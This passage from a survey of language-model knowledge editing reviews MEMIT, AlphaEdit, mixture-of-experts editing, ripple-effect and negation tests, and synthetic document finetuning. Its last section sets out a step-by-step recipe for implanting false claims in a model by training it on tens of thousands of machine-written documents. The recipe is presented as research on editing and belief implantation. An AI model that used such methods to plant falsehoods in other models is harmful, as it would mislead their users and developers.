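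In GPT-J, MEMIT spreads the change across layers 3 to 8. It first finds the state that layer 8 should produce at the end of the subject's name. It then edits layer 3 to close a sixth of the gap between the current state and that target, layer 4 to close a fifth of what remains, and so on up to layer 8, which it edits to close the rest. MEMIT recalculates the gap after each layer because changing one layer alters the input to the next.

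After 10,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J, MEMIT scored 98.9% for efficacy, 88.6% for paraphrases and 73.7% for neighbours, while ROME scored about 50% on all three. MEMIT took 7.4 hours to make the edits. Finetuning reached 99.4% for efficacy but left the model unable to write normal text. On GPT-NeoX, which has 20 billion weights, MEMIT's scores were only slightly lower than on GPT-J.

All those edits inserted false statements. In a test much closer to correcting a model, Meng and colleagues also used MEMIT to make 10,000 edits from zsRE, a set of questions with true answers. GPT-J's accuracy rose from 26.4% to 96.7% on the original questions and from 25.8% to 89.7% on paraphrases. As with ordinary training, though, each edit works in only one direction, so the reverse of a fact needs its own edit.

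### AlphaEdit and a stream of corrections

A developer would more likely find errors a few at a time and edit the same model repeatedly than correct them all in one large batch. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) reports that as ROME or MEMIT put facts into GPT-J one after another, the neighbourhood score declined steadily and the model lost facts from earlier edits. The model lost almost three times as many of these facts under ROME as under MEMIT.

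Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, tried to prevent the damage by confining each change to directions that the preserved facts do not use. In the worked example, suppose the editor wants to protect the key $(1,0)$. The change may then respond only to the second number in a key. Ignoring a term that keeps the change small, the new matrix is

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0.5\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

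It still turns $(0.6,0.8)$ into $(1,0)$, and it leaves the key $(1,0)$ unchanged. But the key $(0.8,-0.6)$, which ROME left alone, now gives $(0.5,0)$. The guarantee covers only the keys the editor chose to protect. If the editor had protected $(0,1)$ as well, no edit would have been possible, because there would have been no spare direction left.

Real keys have thousands of numbers, which leaves more room. Fang and colleagues collect keys from 100,000 Wikipedia facts and look for directions in which these keys have almost no extent (eigenvalues of $K_0K_0^T$ below 0.01, where $K_0$ holds the protected keys). The matrix $P$ projects any change onto those directions, which together form the null space. The full formula is

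$$\Delta=RK_1^TP\,(K_pK_p^TP+K_1K_1^TP+I)^{-1}$$

where $K_p$ contains the keys of earlier edits, so that a new correction does not overwrite an old one. The table shows Llama 3, with 8 billion weights, after 2,000 CounterFact edits in batches of 100.

| Method | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 7.9% | 10.6% | 89.5% |
| ROME | 64.4% | 61.4% | 49.4% |
| MEMIT | 65.7% | 64.7% | 51.6% |
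| AlphaEdit | 98.9% | 94.2% | 67.9% |

Fang and colleagues also gave the edited models six general language tests, on subjects such as grammar, the sentiment of film reviews, and school and university material. After 2,000 edits with the older methods, Llama 3's scores were approaching zero. With AlphaEdit, they stayed at their original level through 3,000 edits.

### What repeated edits still damage

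AlphaEdit's protection fails after enough edits. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, confirmed the main scores at 2,000 edits and then continued to 10,000. Llama 3's score on MMLU, a test of school and university subjects, fell from about 0.6 to near 0.1. Its score on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, fell from above 0.8 to below 0.1. It also got worse at telling dangerous requests from harmless ones after about 5,000 edits. GPT-J and GPT-2 XL held up better on the general tests, although their scores were lower to begin with.

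At 5,000 edits, the editing scores of all four models had fallen to about 50%, the level expected from guessing. At 10,000 edits, GPT-J's score had recovered to 97.8% and Llama 3's to 69.4%. Suresh and Hariharan could not tell whether GPT-J's recovery was real or was produced by the evaluation, so the exact point of collapse is uncertain. The steady decline in scores on the general tests is better evidence of damage.

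They also found that the edited models wrote incoherent text after 2,000 edits, although the efficacy score was still 99%. This was partly because of a fault in the published code for generating text. Replacing that code fixed the unedited models but not the edited ones, and it remains unclear whether the editing or some other fault caused the remaining incoherence.

Editing may damage neighbouring facts more than the usual scores show. *SUIT* (Park, Kim and Jo, 2025) tested only facts that the model got right before editing, and checked whether it still generated the same answer rather than only comparing two probabilities. After 1,000 AlphaEdit edits in batches of 100, Llama 3 kept only 31% of its correct answers about neighbouring subjects. When the edits were made one at a time, it kept 16.5%. MEMIT did much worse with edits made one at a time, leaving the model with 0% on every measure.

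The same AlphaEdit edits that wiped out more than two thirds of the neighbouring facts lowered Llama 3's average score on general language tests only from 63.4 to 62.2. A developer who ran only those tests would have missed the loss.

Park and colleagues trace the leak to the keys. The key for "unicorn" contains features specific to unicorns and features that many names share, such as being a noun. An edit that responds to the shared features will affect many subjects. Their method, SUIT, estimates the shared part from 10,000 names and removes it from the key before computing the edit. It also limits the change in value to two directions, one that mainly promotes the new answer and one that mainly suppresses the old. After 1,000 edits, Llama 3 kept 72% to 74% of the neighbouring facts, a large improvement, and over 99% of the edits still worked.

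Another objection concerns zsRE, where MEMIT's score on unrelated facts fell only from 27.0% to 26.6% after 10,000 edits. The unedited score was already low, so the small drop is weak evidence that the edits did little damage. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, checked 2,000 of these unrelated questions and found that Llama 3's answers matched the official ones on only about a third. When its answer was wrong, it still got 37.6% of the official answer's tokens right, because the test supplies the earlier tokens and some endings are easy to guess. After "Massachusetts", for instance, "Institute of Technology" is likely whatever the question was. Liu and colleagues recommend comparing the model's probabilities before and after the edit, without using an official answer.

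None of these experiments shows how much damage a single edit does to a modern model under the strict tests. The losses build up over hundreds or thousands of edits, but correcting the unicorn takes only one. ROME's loss of about four points on neighbouring subjects in GPT-J is more relevant to that case, although it comes from the lenient score.

### Newer models

The formulas assume that whatever the edited matrix outputs goes straight into the running state. Gemma 2 has an extra step that rescales the MLP's output first, and AlphaEdit's efficacy there was only 45%, according to Suresh and Hariharan. They suspect the rescaling. Qwen2.5 reached 99.8% under the same conditions. (Phi-3 also failed, but in their tests it could barely tell right answers from wrong ones before any editing, so that result says little about AlphaEdit.)

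A bigger change is the move to mixture-of-experts models, in which each MLP gives way to a collection of smaller ones, the experts. A router picks a few experts for each token. *Scalable Knowledge Editing for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs via Tensor-Structured Updates* (2026) lists GPT-OSS, DeepSeek-v4 and Qwen3.6 among the leading models with this design. The layer's output is a weighted sum,

$$v=\sum_n g_n\,E_n(u)$$

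where $u$ is the input, $E_n(u)$ the output of expert $n$, and $g_n$ its weight, which is zero for every expert that the router didn't pick.

*MoEEdit* (Gu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) explains why this makes editing harder. One Qwen3 model has 128 experts per layer and uses eight for each token. Editing all 128 takes far too much computation, while editing a few is unreliable because the router may select others in a different context. The state at "unicorn" might go to one set of experts in a quiz question and to another in a news report. Even when an edited expert is active, the other active experts dilute its contribution.

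The edit can also change which experts the routers in later layers select, since the selection depends on the state that reaches each router. Gu and colleagues measure the similarity between the selections before and after the edit by dividing the number of experts selected both times by the number selected at least once. If one of eight experts is replaced, the similarity falls to $7/9$, or about 0.78.

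Their remedy gives each expert its own version of AlphaEdit's projection, which keeps the layer's output for the protected facts, and therefore the input to later routers, nearly the same. To reduce computation, they update the experts one at a time instead of solving for all of them together. They report higher efficacy and paraphrase scores on CounterFact and zsRE than they got by adapting editors designed for ordinary models, with little change in routing. Weight editing is therefore still possible with the newer design, though more complicated.

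### Whether an edit survives further training

Developers often finetune an edited model for a new task, which can undo the edit. In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025) edited several models, finetuned them on questions unrelated to the edits, and tested the edits again. They tested 254 combinations of model, editor, number of edits and type of finetuning. The table shows the share of 1,000 zsRE edits that worked. LoRA is a form of finetuning that uses fewer computing resources by training small added matrices and leaving the original weights unchanged.

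| Model and editor | Before finetuning | After LoRA | After full finetuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 99.1% | 84.5% | 98.7% |
| GPT-J, AlphaEdit | 99.3% | 84.7% | 99.0% |
| GPT-2 XL, MEMIT | 77.9% | 43.5% | 81.2% |
| GPT-2 XL, AlphaEdit | 93.1% | 54.5% | 24.7% |
| Llama 2, MEMIT | 51.4% | 46.5% | 10.2% |
| Llama 2, AlphaEdit | 93.2% | 50.5% | 24.4% |

Full finetuning barely affected the edits in GPT-J but destroyed most of those in Llama 2, and in GPT-2 XL a few MEMIT edits that had first failed began to work. AlphaEdit's edits were generally more fragile than MEMIT's. Cheng and colleagues suggest that this is a side effect of how AlphaEdit protects the model's other knowledge: it stores edits in directions that ordinary text hardly uses, so further training can overwrite them without making the model worse at its new task.

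Finetuning only the unedited layers removed more edits than finetuning all the layers, so leaving the edited layers alone doesn't protect the edits. This may be because the edit responds to a particular key for "unicorn", which the earlier layers produce. If training changes those layers, the key changes too and may no longer match.

*Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) found that, across four finetuning tasks, facts from the original training stayed largely intact while the model lost more of the edited ones. An edit saying that a unicorn has a single horn may therefore last better than a false one, because the original training also supports it, though existing comparisons don't settle this. Cheng and colleagues found bigger losses for the true facts in zsRE than for the falsehoods in CounterFact, but zsRE requires the model to give the right answer, while CounterFact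 only requires the new answer to be more probable than the old.

A developer who relies on edits should therefore keep a list of them, test them after every round of finetuning and reapply any that have failed.

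## Tests of whether an edited fact behaves like knowledge

An edit can survive further training and still be shallow. Someone who learns that a unicorn has one horn can also work out that three unicorns have three horns between them, and that a book that says they have four is wrong. Most editing scores cover only the edited question, a few rewordings and some neighbouring facts.

*Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) takes a higher standard from belief revision, the philosophical study of how a rational person should change their beliefs when they learn something new. ("Belief" here means answering and acting consistently as if a claim were true, whatever a model may or may not experience.) In the classical theory, a person who learns something that contradicts their beliefs must drop some of them to restore consistency, preferably those that explain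 least. Philosophers have never agreed on an exact rule for choosing which to drop. Bayesian theories instead use degrees of belief, so new evidence shifts the probability of every related claim.

Editing methods have a much narrower goal than either theory. They make a model give a new output for one prompt, and the calculation does not specify what else should change.

### Why the right result is often unclear

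Hase and colleagues list twelve open problems with treating editing as belief revision. Several make it hard to say what even a perfectly edited model should answer.

One problem is that a new fact can fit many possible worlds. Suppose an editor tells a model that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots. Both might be American, both Canadian, or both from somewhere else, and there is no accepted way to assign probabilities to these options. Denials often cause this problem. If the British prime minister no longer lives at 10 Downing Street, we still don't know where they do live. Similarly, "A unicorn does not have four horns" would be a poor correction because it leaves every other number open.

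Edits to core beliefs are even harder to evaluate. They would test a method most severely, but nobody knows their consequences well enough to write down the right answers. If the moon were made of cheese, the history of the solar system would have to be different, and the Apollo astronauts might have brought back cheese and reported it as rock. The unicorn is an easy case by comparison, because its horn matters to little besides heraldry and some old stories.

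Edit requests also lack context. A typical request consists of a prompt, such as "The Space Needle is in", and a target, such as "London". A person who heard this would want to know who said so and on what evidence. Without that information, it isn't clear that the model should accept the claim. Developers want a model to accept their corrections and to resist falsehoods from untrustworthy users, but the usual tests always count acceptance as a success.

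A model may not have a single set of beliefs to edit. It learned from text by many authors who disagreed with each other, and some researchers think of it as a simulator of those authors. On this view, beliefs belong only to whichever author the model is imitating, and an edit doesn't specify which author it applies to. The model might say unicorns have one horn when it writes like an encyclopedia and four when it writes like a fantasy novelist. Developers also train models to give truthful answers, which encourages a single consistent view, though nobody knows how strong this effect is. When an edit fails to carry over to a new context, the cause may therefore be the editing method, the model's general inconsistency, or its imitation of different authors.

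Hase and colleagues also complain that almost every test involves changing a true answer to a false one. They cite an earlier study in which inserting falsehoods was easier than correcting mistakes, perhaps because a lot of training text supports the mistakes a model makes consistently.

### A comparison with an ideal reasoner

Hase and colleagues trained a model only on a small artificial world, so that questions would have clear right answers. They took people, places and things from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and generated 204 million tokens of simple sentences such as "Arthur Green occupation architect". Some properties depended on others, as a person's occupation did on where they had studied. The same person might appear with different schools, but the most frequent one counted as true. A transformer with 83 million weights learned more than 90% of the 100,000 true facts.

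The researchers then fitted a Bayesian model to the same sentences. It starts with one imaginary observation of each possible answer and adds the real ones. If $n_o$ sentences give the answer $o$ for a subject $s$ and relation $r$, its probability is

$$p(o\mid s,r)=\frac{1+n_o}{\sum_{o'}(1+n_{o'})}$$

For a property that depends on another, the Bayesian model averages over the possibilities:

$$p(\text{job})=\sum_{\text{school}}p(\text{job}\mid\text{school})\;p(\text{school})$$

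The test treats an edit as extra sentences, 1,000 of them in one version. In an invented example, there are only two schools, and eight sentences place Green at the school of architecture and none at the law school. The probability that Green went to the school of architecture is $9/10$. If 70% of architecture graduates and 2% of law graduates become architects, the probability that Green is an architect is $0.9\times0.7+0.1\times0.02$, or about 63%. An edit that moves Green to the law school adds 1,000 sentences placing Green there. The probability of architecture school falls to $9/1010$, and the probability that Green is an architect to about 3%.

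Hase and colleagues made 5,000 edits to the transformer, using a form of LoRA finetuning that makes a rank-one change to the MLP matrices, much as ROME does. The table shows how often the transformer's answer agreed with the Bayesian one for edits that should also have changed the answer to a second question about the same subject.

| Question | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| The edited fact | 90% | 100% |
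| The dependent fact about the same subject | 97% | 1% |
| The same relation for another subject | 91% | 90% |
| The dependent relation for another subject | 98% | 98% |

On the usual measures, these edits worked every time and left other subjects alone, but they almost never changed the dependent fact as they should have. For example, after one edit changed the school of Grace Stone Coates, her most likely occupation should have switched from Hollywood producer to politician, but the transformer didn't make the switch. Across these edits, the average gap between the transformer's probabilities for the dependent facts and the Bayesian ones grew from 0.34 to 0.59.

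The 1% probably makes editing look worse than it would in ordinary use. In this artificial world, only a person's school affects their occupation, so the Bayesian model ignores sentences about Coates's own work when it estimates what she does. In the real world, good evidence that somebody produced films would still hold after a correction about where they studied. The transformer was also tiny, and Hase and colleagues accept that a larger one might do better.

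Another part of the test used sentences containing "not", "and", "or" and "is true". After the edit, the transformer gave a high probability to the new school, but not to the claim that a sentence naming that school "is true". But its probabilities for a sentence and its negation were about as inconsistent before the edit as after it. The transformer seems never to have learned what these words mean, so this part of the test is weak evidence about the edits.

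### Questions that follow from an edit

Researchers had already found similar failures in models trained on ordinary text. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduced RippleEdits, a test with six kinds of follow-up question. The table shows each kind for an edit that gives the musician Prince an extra sibling, Nicholas Carminowe.

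| Kind of question | Example | Right answer after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Who is a sibling of Nicholas Carminowe? | Prince |
| Compositionality I | What is the profession of Prince's sibling? | Carminowe's profession |
| Compositionality II | Who is a sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | Carminowe |
| Subject aliasing | Who is a sibling of Prince Roger Nelson? | Carminowe |
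| Preservation | Who is another sibling of Prince? | Tyka Nelson, as before |
| Relation specificity | Who is Prince's mother? | The same as before |

The two kinds of compositionality question both take two steps, but the edited fact comes first in one and second in the other. To answer "Is the number of horns on a unicorn odd?", the model recalls the edited fact and then decides whether the number is odd. To answer "How many horns does the animal on the Scottish royal coat of arms have?", it must identify the animal as a unicorn before it can use the edited fact.

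The test set has 2,000 recent additions to Wikidata, 1,000 false changes to random facts and 1,000 false changes to facts about popular subjects. Cohen and colleagues scored only edits that had worked on the direct question, and used only follow-up questions that the model could answer correctly before the edit. Even so, ROME, MEMIT and MEND (which trains a second network to compute the weight changes) averaged between 38% and 66% on these questions.

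Popular subjects were particularly hard. ROME's score for logical generalisation on GPT-J was 53.8% for random facts and 5.5% for popular ones, perhaps because more facts depend on a popular subject. ROME did better on larger models, at least up to 20 billion weights.

An edit can damage related facts as well as leave them out of date. Cohen and colleagues read 200 of ROME's failures on such facts in a LLaMA model with 7 billion weights. The model gave the old answer in 20.5% of them. In 45% it avoided answering, for instance by calling the matter a mystery, and in the rest it gave a new wrong answer or unrelated text.

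*MQUAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tested longer chains, with questions that require two to four facts in a row. In one, the model must name the city where the employer of WALL-E's creator has its headquarters. The original answer is Emeryville, because Andrew Stanton created the film character WALL-E and works for Pixar, which is based there. Two edits make James Watt the creator and move his employer, the University of Glasgow, to Beijing, which becomes the right answer. Each chain has three differently worded questions, and the model passes if it answers any of them correctly. GPT-J could recall every fact in the chains that the edits did not change.

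| Method on GPT-J | Edited facts recalled | Multi-step questions answered | The same, with written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit (original answers) | – | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| Finetuning | 46.9% | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| MEND | 73.2% | 8.0% | 11.7% |
| ROME | 88.3% | 7.4% | 19.9% |
| MEMIT | 96.2% | 7.0% | 11.8% |

Before any editing, GPT-J could answer only about 40% of the questions (first row), although it could recall every fact in the chains. A perfect edit would therefore score about 40% here, and MEMIT's 7% should be compared with that.

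ROME and MEMIT do no better when the edits reflect real changes, such as a new prime minister. In a second set of questions, based on such changes, both methods inserted every new fact, but GPT-J then answered only 0.3% of the multi-step questions correctly, compared with 34.3% for the original facts. MEND did better. When GPT-J wrote out its reasoning, it answered 38.2% correctly after MEND's edits, compared with 46.8% before editing. Zhong and colleagues suggest that MEND may be especially good at editing relations such as head of state.

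Park and colleagues returned to RippleEdits in 2025 with newer methods, making 100 single edits to facts about popular subjects.

| Kind of question | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | SUIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | 0.188 | 0.210 | 0.257 |
| Compositionality I | 0.256 | 0.482 | 0.497 |
| Compositionality II | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Subject aliasing | 0.131 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Preservation | 0.074 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
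| Relation specificity | 0.220 | 0.597 | 0.500 |

All three methods scored zero on questions that identified the edited subject only through another subject. These editors change how an early or middle layer responds to the key for the subject's name, but a question about the founder of Paisley Park Records doesn't contain the name "Prince". The model may work out who the founder is only in layers after the edited ones, so the edit would have no effect. Writing out the intermediate step would put the name in the text, which may explain why ROME did better with written reasoning in the tests by Zhong and colleagues.

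The scores of exactly zero for three methods still warrant some caution. In 2023, ROME and MEMIT scored nearly 40% on the same kind of question in GPT-2, averaged over all three sets of facts. The test used only 100 edits, so few usable questions may have remained after filtering. MEMIT's 0.131 for aliases is far below the results of Cohen and colleagues, where every method scored at least 86.8%, so something in the setup may have put MEMIT at a disadvantage.

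### Feeding the model part of the answer

The scores for the edited fact itself can be misleading too. Many tests use teacher forcing, a technique from training. To check whether a model answers "Horacio Coppola" when asked whom the photographer Grete Stern married, the tester looks at the model's first token, then supplies the correct first token whatever the model chose, looks at the second, and so on. The score for a question $x$ with the right answer $y_1,\dots,y_T$ is the share of tokens that the model gets right with this help:

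$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbf{1}\left[y_t=\arg\max_v P(v\mid x,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})\right]$$

Each token of the right answer counts as 1 if it is the model's most likely token and as 0 otherwise. A model that gets the first of three tokens wrong can still score 67%. In ordinary use, it would have to continue from its own wrong token and would probably get the whole answer wrong.

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, measured how much difference this makes. They collected 19,249 questions from three general question sets. For each question a model got wrong, they edited in the right answer, one edit at a time. The study is one of the few to test corrections of real errors. The table shows the scores for 3,000 questions with Llama 3 (8 billion weights). For the last two columns, they put a short instruction before each question. GRACE stores edits in a lookup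 table that the model uses as it runs, and WISE stores them in a separate copy of some of the weights.

| Method | Question alone, teacher forcing | Question alone, own tokens | With instruction, teacher forcing | With instruction, own tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finetuning | 100% | 100% | 93.7% | 80.0% |
| ROME | 98.5% | 96.7% | 93.0% | 85.1% |
| MEMIT | 96.5% | 92.9% | 90.7% | 78.6% |
| GRACE | 99.8% | 99.6% | 41.2% | 3.6% |
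| WISE | 90.8% | 76.5% | 83.8% | 59.2% |

For ROME and MEMIT, teacher forcing added only 2 to 4 points when the test question was identical to the edit, but 8 to 12 points when an instruction came first. It can't help with a single-token answer, such as "one" for the unicorn's horns, because there are no earlier tokens to supply.

The choice of where to end the answer made a bigger difference. The usual tests cut the output off at the length of the right answer. Yang and colleagues let the model continue until it stopped naturally and asked another language model to judge the result. When the prompt contained only the question, ROME's score fell from 95.4% to 47.8% and finetuning's from 100% to 20.2%. The edited models often gave the right answer and then repeated it or added something false. Asked when April Fools' Day ends, one wrote "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd". With an instruction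 before the question, ROME's score fell less, from 78.3% to 55.6%.

A widely quoted result from this work is a drop from about 96% to 38.5%. The lower figure is the average for six methods on Llama 2 after the researchers changed the prompt, the teacher forcing, the cut-off and the scoring all at once. GRACE's score of 1.2% lowers the average, while ROME scored 58.5% on the same model and 69.1% on Llama 3. These results are disappointing for methods reported to work nearly every time, but a single ROME edit still corrected more than half of the models' real errors under strict conditions. Yang and colleagues found few side effects from single edits. After 1,000 edits made one at a time, ROME's score was 0.1%.

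A tester should therefore let the model finish its answer. If the model says a unicorn has one horn but describes a herd of four-horned unicorns in the next sentence, the edit has failed.

### Negation and true-or-false questions

A model might also give the new answer where it doesn't belong. In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) edited models to say that the mother language of Danielle Darrieux, a French actress, is English. They then asked the models to complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not", and the models often still answered "English".

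They tested nine editing methods, including MEMIT and AlphaEdit, on four sets of facts, making 2,000 edits per set in batches of 100. They also reversed the experiment, editing the model with "is not English" and then asking what the language is. The table shows how often Llama 3 gave the edited word, from the lowest to the highest of the nine methods.

| Set of facts | Edited with "is", asked "is" | Edited with "is", asked "is not" | Edited with "is not", asked "is" |
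|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 96–98% | 67–77% | 76–86% |
| zsRE | 94–96% | 83–89% | 82–92% |
| MQuAKE | 78–97% | 52–65% | 67–82% |
| WikiCounterfact | 65–78% | 4–8% | 34–56% |

Only the first column shows correct behaviour. In the other two, the edited word is the one answer that the edit rules out. On the first three sets, adding "not" to either the edit or the question made surprisingly little difference.

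Liu and colleagues write that all the methods fail completely on all four sets, but their figures for WikiCounterfact don't support this. Llama 3 rarely gave the edited word after "is not" on that set. The share of these wrong completions was more than 90% lower than on CounterFact, while the share of successful edits was only about a quarter lower, so less successful editing can't explain the difference. A second model, Qwen2.5, showed much the same pattern, giving the edited word after "is not" 2% to 15% of the time on WikiCounterfact.

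Liu and colleagues' explanation is that the edits exploit shortcuts. They compare editing with adversarial attacks, in which someone makes a tiny change to a model's input that produces a chosen output without changing what the input means to a person. An editing method also looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen output. It adjusts the model to give "English" near "Darrieux", using no examples where "English" would be wrong. The smallest change may be a direct link between the two words that ignores everything in between. Liu and colleagues believe that precise editing fundamentally conflicts with full understanding, and that better tuning won't remove the conflict.

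This is plausible because a transformer computes its state at "Darrieux" before it processes "is" or "is not", so an edit at that token pushes towards "English" in either case. Later layers would have to cancel the push at "not". But an unedited model has the same difficulty with "French", and may sometimes complete "is not" with it too. The main results don't include an unedited model for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the failure comes from editing rather than the model's ordinary trouble with negation. The rates also come from models with up to 2,000 edits, and a single edit might do better.

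In a second test, Liu and colleagues turned each edited fact into a statement and asked the model whether it was true or false. After MEMIT's edits on CounterFact, Qwen2.5 supplied the edited answer 93.4% of the time but judged only 37.3% of the statements correctly. Across all nine methods, the model judged between 27% and 37% of the statements correctly on CounterFact and between 46% and 55% on zsRE.

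Every statement was true according to the edits, so random guessing would score 50%. Scores well below that suggest that the model was still judging the statements by the old fact, though it may simply tend to answer "false". Hochman and colleagues found several routes to an answer, and if the model was still using the old fact, the edit may have redirected only one of them.

Both tests are easy to apply to the unicorn. After the correction, the model should call "A unicorn has four horns" false and "A unicorn has one horn" true. It should also answer no when asked whether it is wrong to say that a unicorn has one horn.

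### Written reasoning that rejects the edit

Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer. This could help an edited model answer multi-step questions, since it may write out the intermediate facts they need. But the reasoning could also include arguments against the edited fact.

*CRANE* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Vision-R1, a reasoning model with 7 billion weights that takes pictures as well as text. The model was given a photograph of the Central Library of the National Autonomous University of Mexico, with a statement that the institution was Brasenose College, Oxford. When allowed to answer freely, the model identified the building correctly in its reasoning, noted the contradiction and rejected the statement. Its teacher-forced score was still nearly perfect, because that test feeds in the answer and gives the model no chance to reason.

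Huang and colleagues had another model check the reasoning. An edit counted as a success only if the answer was right and the written reasoning relied on the new fact to reach it. When the fact was supplied in the prompt, Vision-R1 succeeded 57.2% of the time if a new photograph of the subject was compatible with the fact, and 10.8% of the time if the photograph clearly conflicted with it. LLaVA-1.5, an older model that doesn't write out its reasoning, scored 99.7% and 92.3%.

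The researchers attribute the difference to reasoning. Their results suggest that reasoning is only part of the explanation, since Qwen2.5-VL, which has no built-in reasoning stage, did worse than Vision-R1, at 23.7% and 6.1%. Newer models may also rely more on the picture.

The correction in this example was in the prompt. Edits to the weights caused a more basic failure. After finetuning, LoRA or WISE, Vision-R1 never gave its reasoning and answer in the required format, and 68% of its responses after WISE were garbled or repetitive. Huang and colleagues did not test ROME or MEMIT, which make narrower edits and may damage the format less.

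It is also debatable whether the rejection was an error. The photograph did show the Mexican library, and a model that accepts any claim contradicting an image it is given would be easy to mislead. The missing-context problem applies here too, since the model was given no reason to accept the statement. A true correction will usually agree with the picture. If someone tells a model that unicorns have one horn and shows it a medieval tapestry of one, the tapestry supports the correction. The two are more likely to conflict when the picture is wrong, such as one showing GPT-2's herd of four-horned unicorns.

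### Methods that handle multi-step questions

The methods that do best on these tests keep the correction outside the weights. Cohen and colleagues put the new fact in the prompt after the words "Imagine that". This beat ROME by 29 percentage points on LLaMA and by more than 10 on GPT-NeoX, averaged over the three sets of facts. With GPT-3 it averaged 78% to 90%, depending on the set. GPT-3 did much worse on logical generalisation for popular subjects, scoring 31%. It often avoided these questions, which does less harm than inventing an answer.

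Zhong and colleagues' method, MeLLo, also finds the corrections that a multi-step question needs. It stores them as sentences and takes the question apart. For the horns of the animal on the Scottish coat of arms, it would work like this:

1. The model writes a first sub-question, "Which horned animal is on the Scottish royal coat of arms?", and gives a tentative answer, "the unicorn".
2. A search fetches the stored correction closest to the sub-question. The model checks whether it contradicts the answer. It doesn't, so the answer stands.
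3. The model writes the next sub-question, "How many horns does a unicorn have?", and tentatively answers "four".
4. The search fetches "A unicorn has one horn". This contradicts the tentative answer, so the model changes it to "one" and gives that as the final answer.

This works even though the original question never mentions unicorns, because the model has written the name before the search uses it. With GPT-J, MeLLo correctly answered 38.9% of the questions with invented edits, about twice as many as ROME with written reasoning and almost as many as the unedited model had answered about the original facts. With GPT-3.5, it answered 52.1% of those questions and 91.1% of the questions about real changes.

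The search gets harder as corrections accumulate. GPT-3.5's score on invented changes fell to 30.9% when the store held the edits for 3,000 questions at once. On real changes, its score fell only to 85.5% when the store held the edits for all 1,868 questions.

Hase and colleagues see some hope for edits to the weights as well. They doubt that a few extra steps of next-word training can bring out an ability to revise beliefs, because ordinary training uses fixed text and never requires that ability. But they cite a study in which models sometimes learned more from the sources that had proved more informative during finetuning. If models pick up some ability to weigh evidence, a better editing method might use it.

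Huang and colleagues' method, CRANE, stores corrections and trains the model to use them. They finetuned Qwen2.5-VL on 6,000 worked examples, then rewarded it through reinforcement learning for citing relevant corrections, following them over conflicting pictures and ignoring irrelevant corrections. The final test used corrections that were not in the training data. When the picture conflicted with the correction, the trained model followed the correction in 96.9% of cases, compared with 6.1% for the model before this training with the correct fact in its prompt.

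On multi-step questions with a conflicting picture, the model used the corrected fact as an intermediate step 96.9% of the time but reached the right final answer only 40.8% of the time. The training also led stored corrections to affect unrelated answers. When a picture had nothing to do with any stored correction, the model kept its answer free of them only 68.1% of the time. A stricter search raised this to 75.4%, which would still leave about one in four such answers at risk from an unrelated correction.

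## Experiments that train the model on many documents

After an edit to a few layers, a model often still gets related questions wrong. Synthetic document finetuning (SDF) instead trains the model on thousands of machine-written documents that all treat one claim as true, which is closer to how it originally learned its facts. The documents mention the claim in many settings and wordings, providing the variety that Allen-Zhu and Li found necessary in their invented biographies.

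### Writing the documents and training on them

*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest comparison of SDF with prompting and weight editing. The researchers usually implanted one false claim at a time in Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion weights, using a four-step procedure.

1. They started from a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the claim is true, with background, supporting reasons and consequences.
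2. A language model listed kinds of document that might mention the claim, such as textbooks and news articles, thought of ideas for each kind, and wrote the documents. It then criticised and revised them.
3. The researchers put the same short marker at the top of every document and mixed in an equal number of ordinary web texts.
4. They finetuned the model to predict the next token throughout this mixture, except in the marker itself. They used LoRA, the cheaper form of finetuning.

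One claim took 40,000 synthetic documents and 40,000 web texts. The synthetic documents averaged about 500 tokens, or 20 million tokens in all.

The long description in the first step answers one of the objections that Hase, Hofweber and colleagues raised, that a new fact can fit many possible worlds. If gravity weakened with the cube of distance, the Earth's year might change, or something might keep it the same, and the description can specify which.

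Slocum and colleagues also tried smaller sets of 500, 2,000 and 10,000 documents. Models usually began to answer in line with the claim between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, and adding more continued to help with the least plausible claims. The original training text may contain more than 40,000 documents on a popular subject, but the finetuning data doesn't include them.

The variety of the documents mattered on some tests but hardly at all on others. The researchers always used 40,000 documents but varied the number of different instructions used to generate them. At one extreme, the documents were just paraphrases of the original description. Models trained on these did about as well as the others on direct questions, such as "How many horns does a unicorn have?", but much worse when they had to apply the claim to something else. A developer who asked only direct questions would not notice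 the difference.

Training also worked better when the documents stated the claim clearly and agreed with the description. How realistic the documents looked mattered much less, and it made no difference whether they cited famous institutions, invented ones or none. The original Llama model rated many of the documents as obviously machine-written but still learned from them.

Invented conversations between a user and an assistant worked in place of documents, provided the model trained on both sides of the conversation. This is useful for models such as GPT-4.1, which outsiders could finetune only on conversations.

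### Prompting, editing and SDF on 24 false claims

The main comparison used claims of four kinds.

| Kind of claim | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Contradicts basic knowledge | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |
| Subtle technical falsehood | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane |
| False event from before the end of the model's training text | 5 | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to LIV Golf in 2022 |
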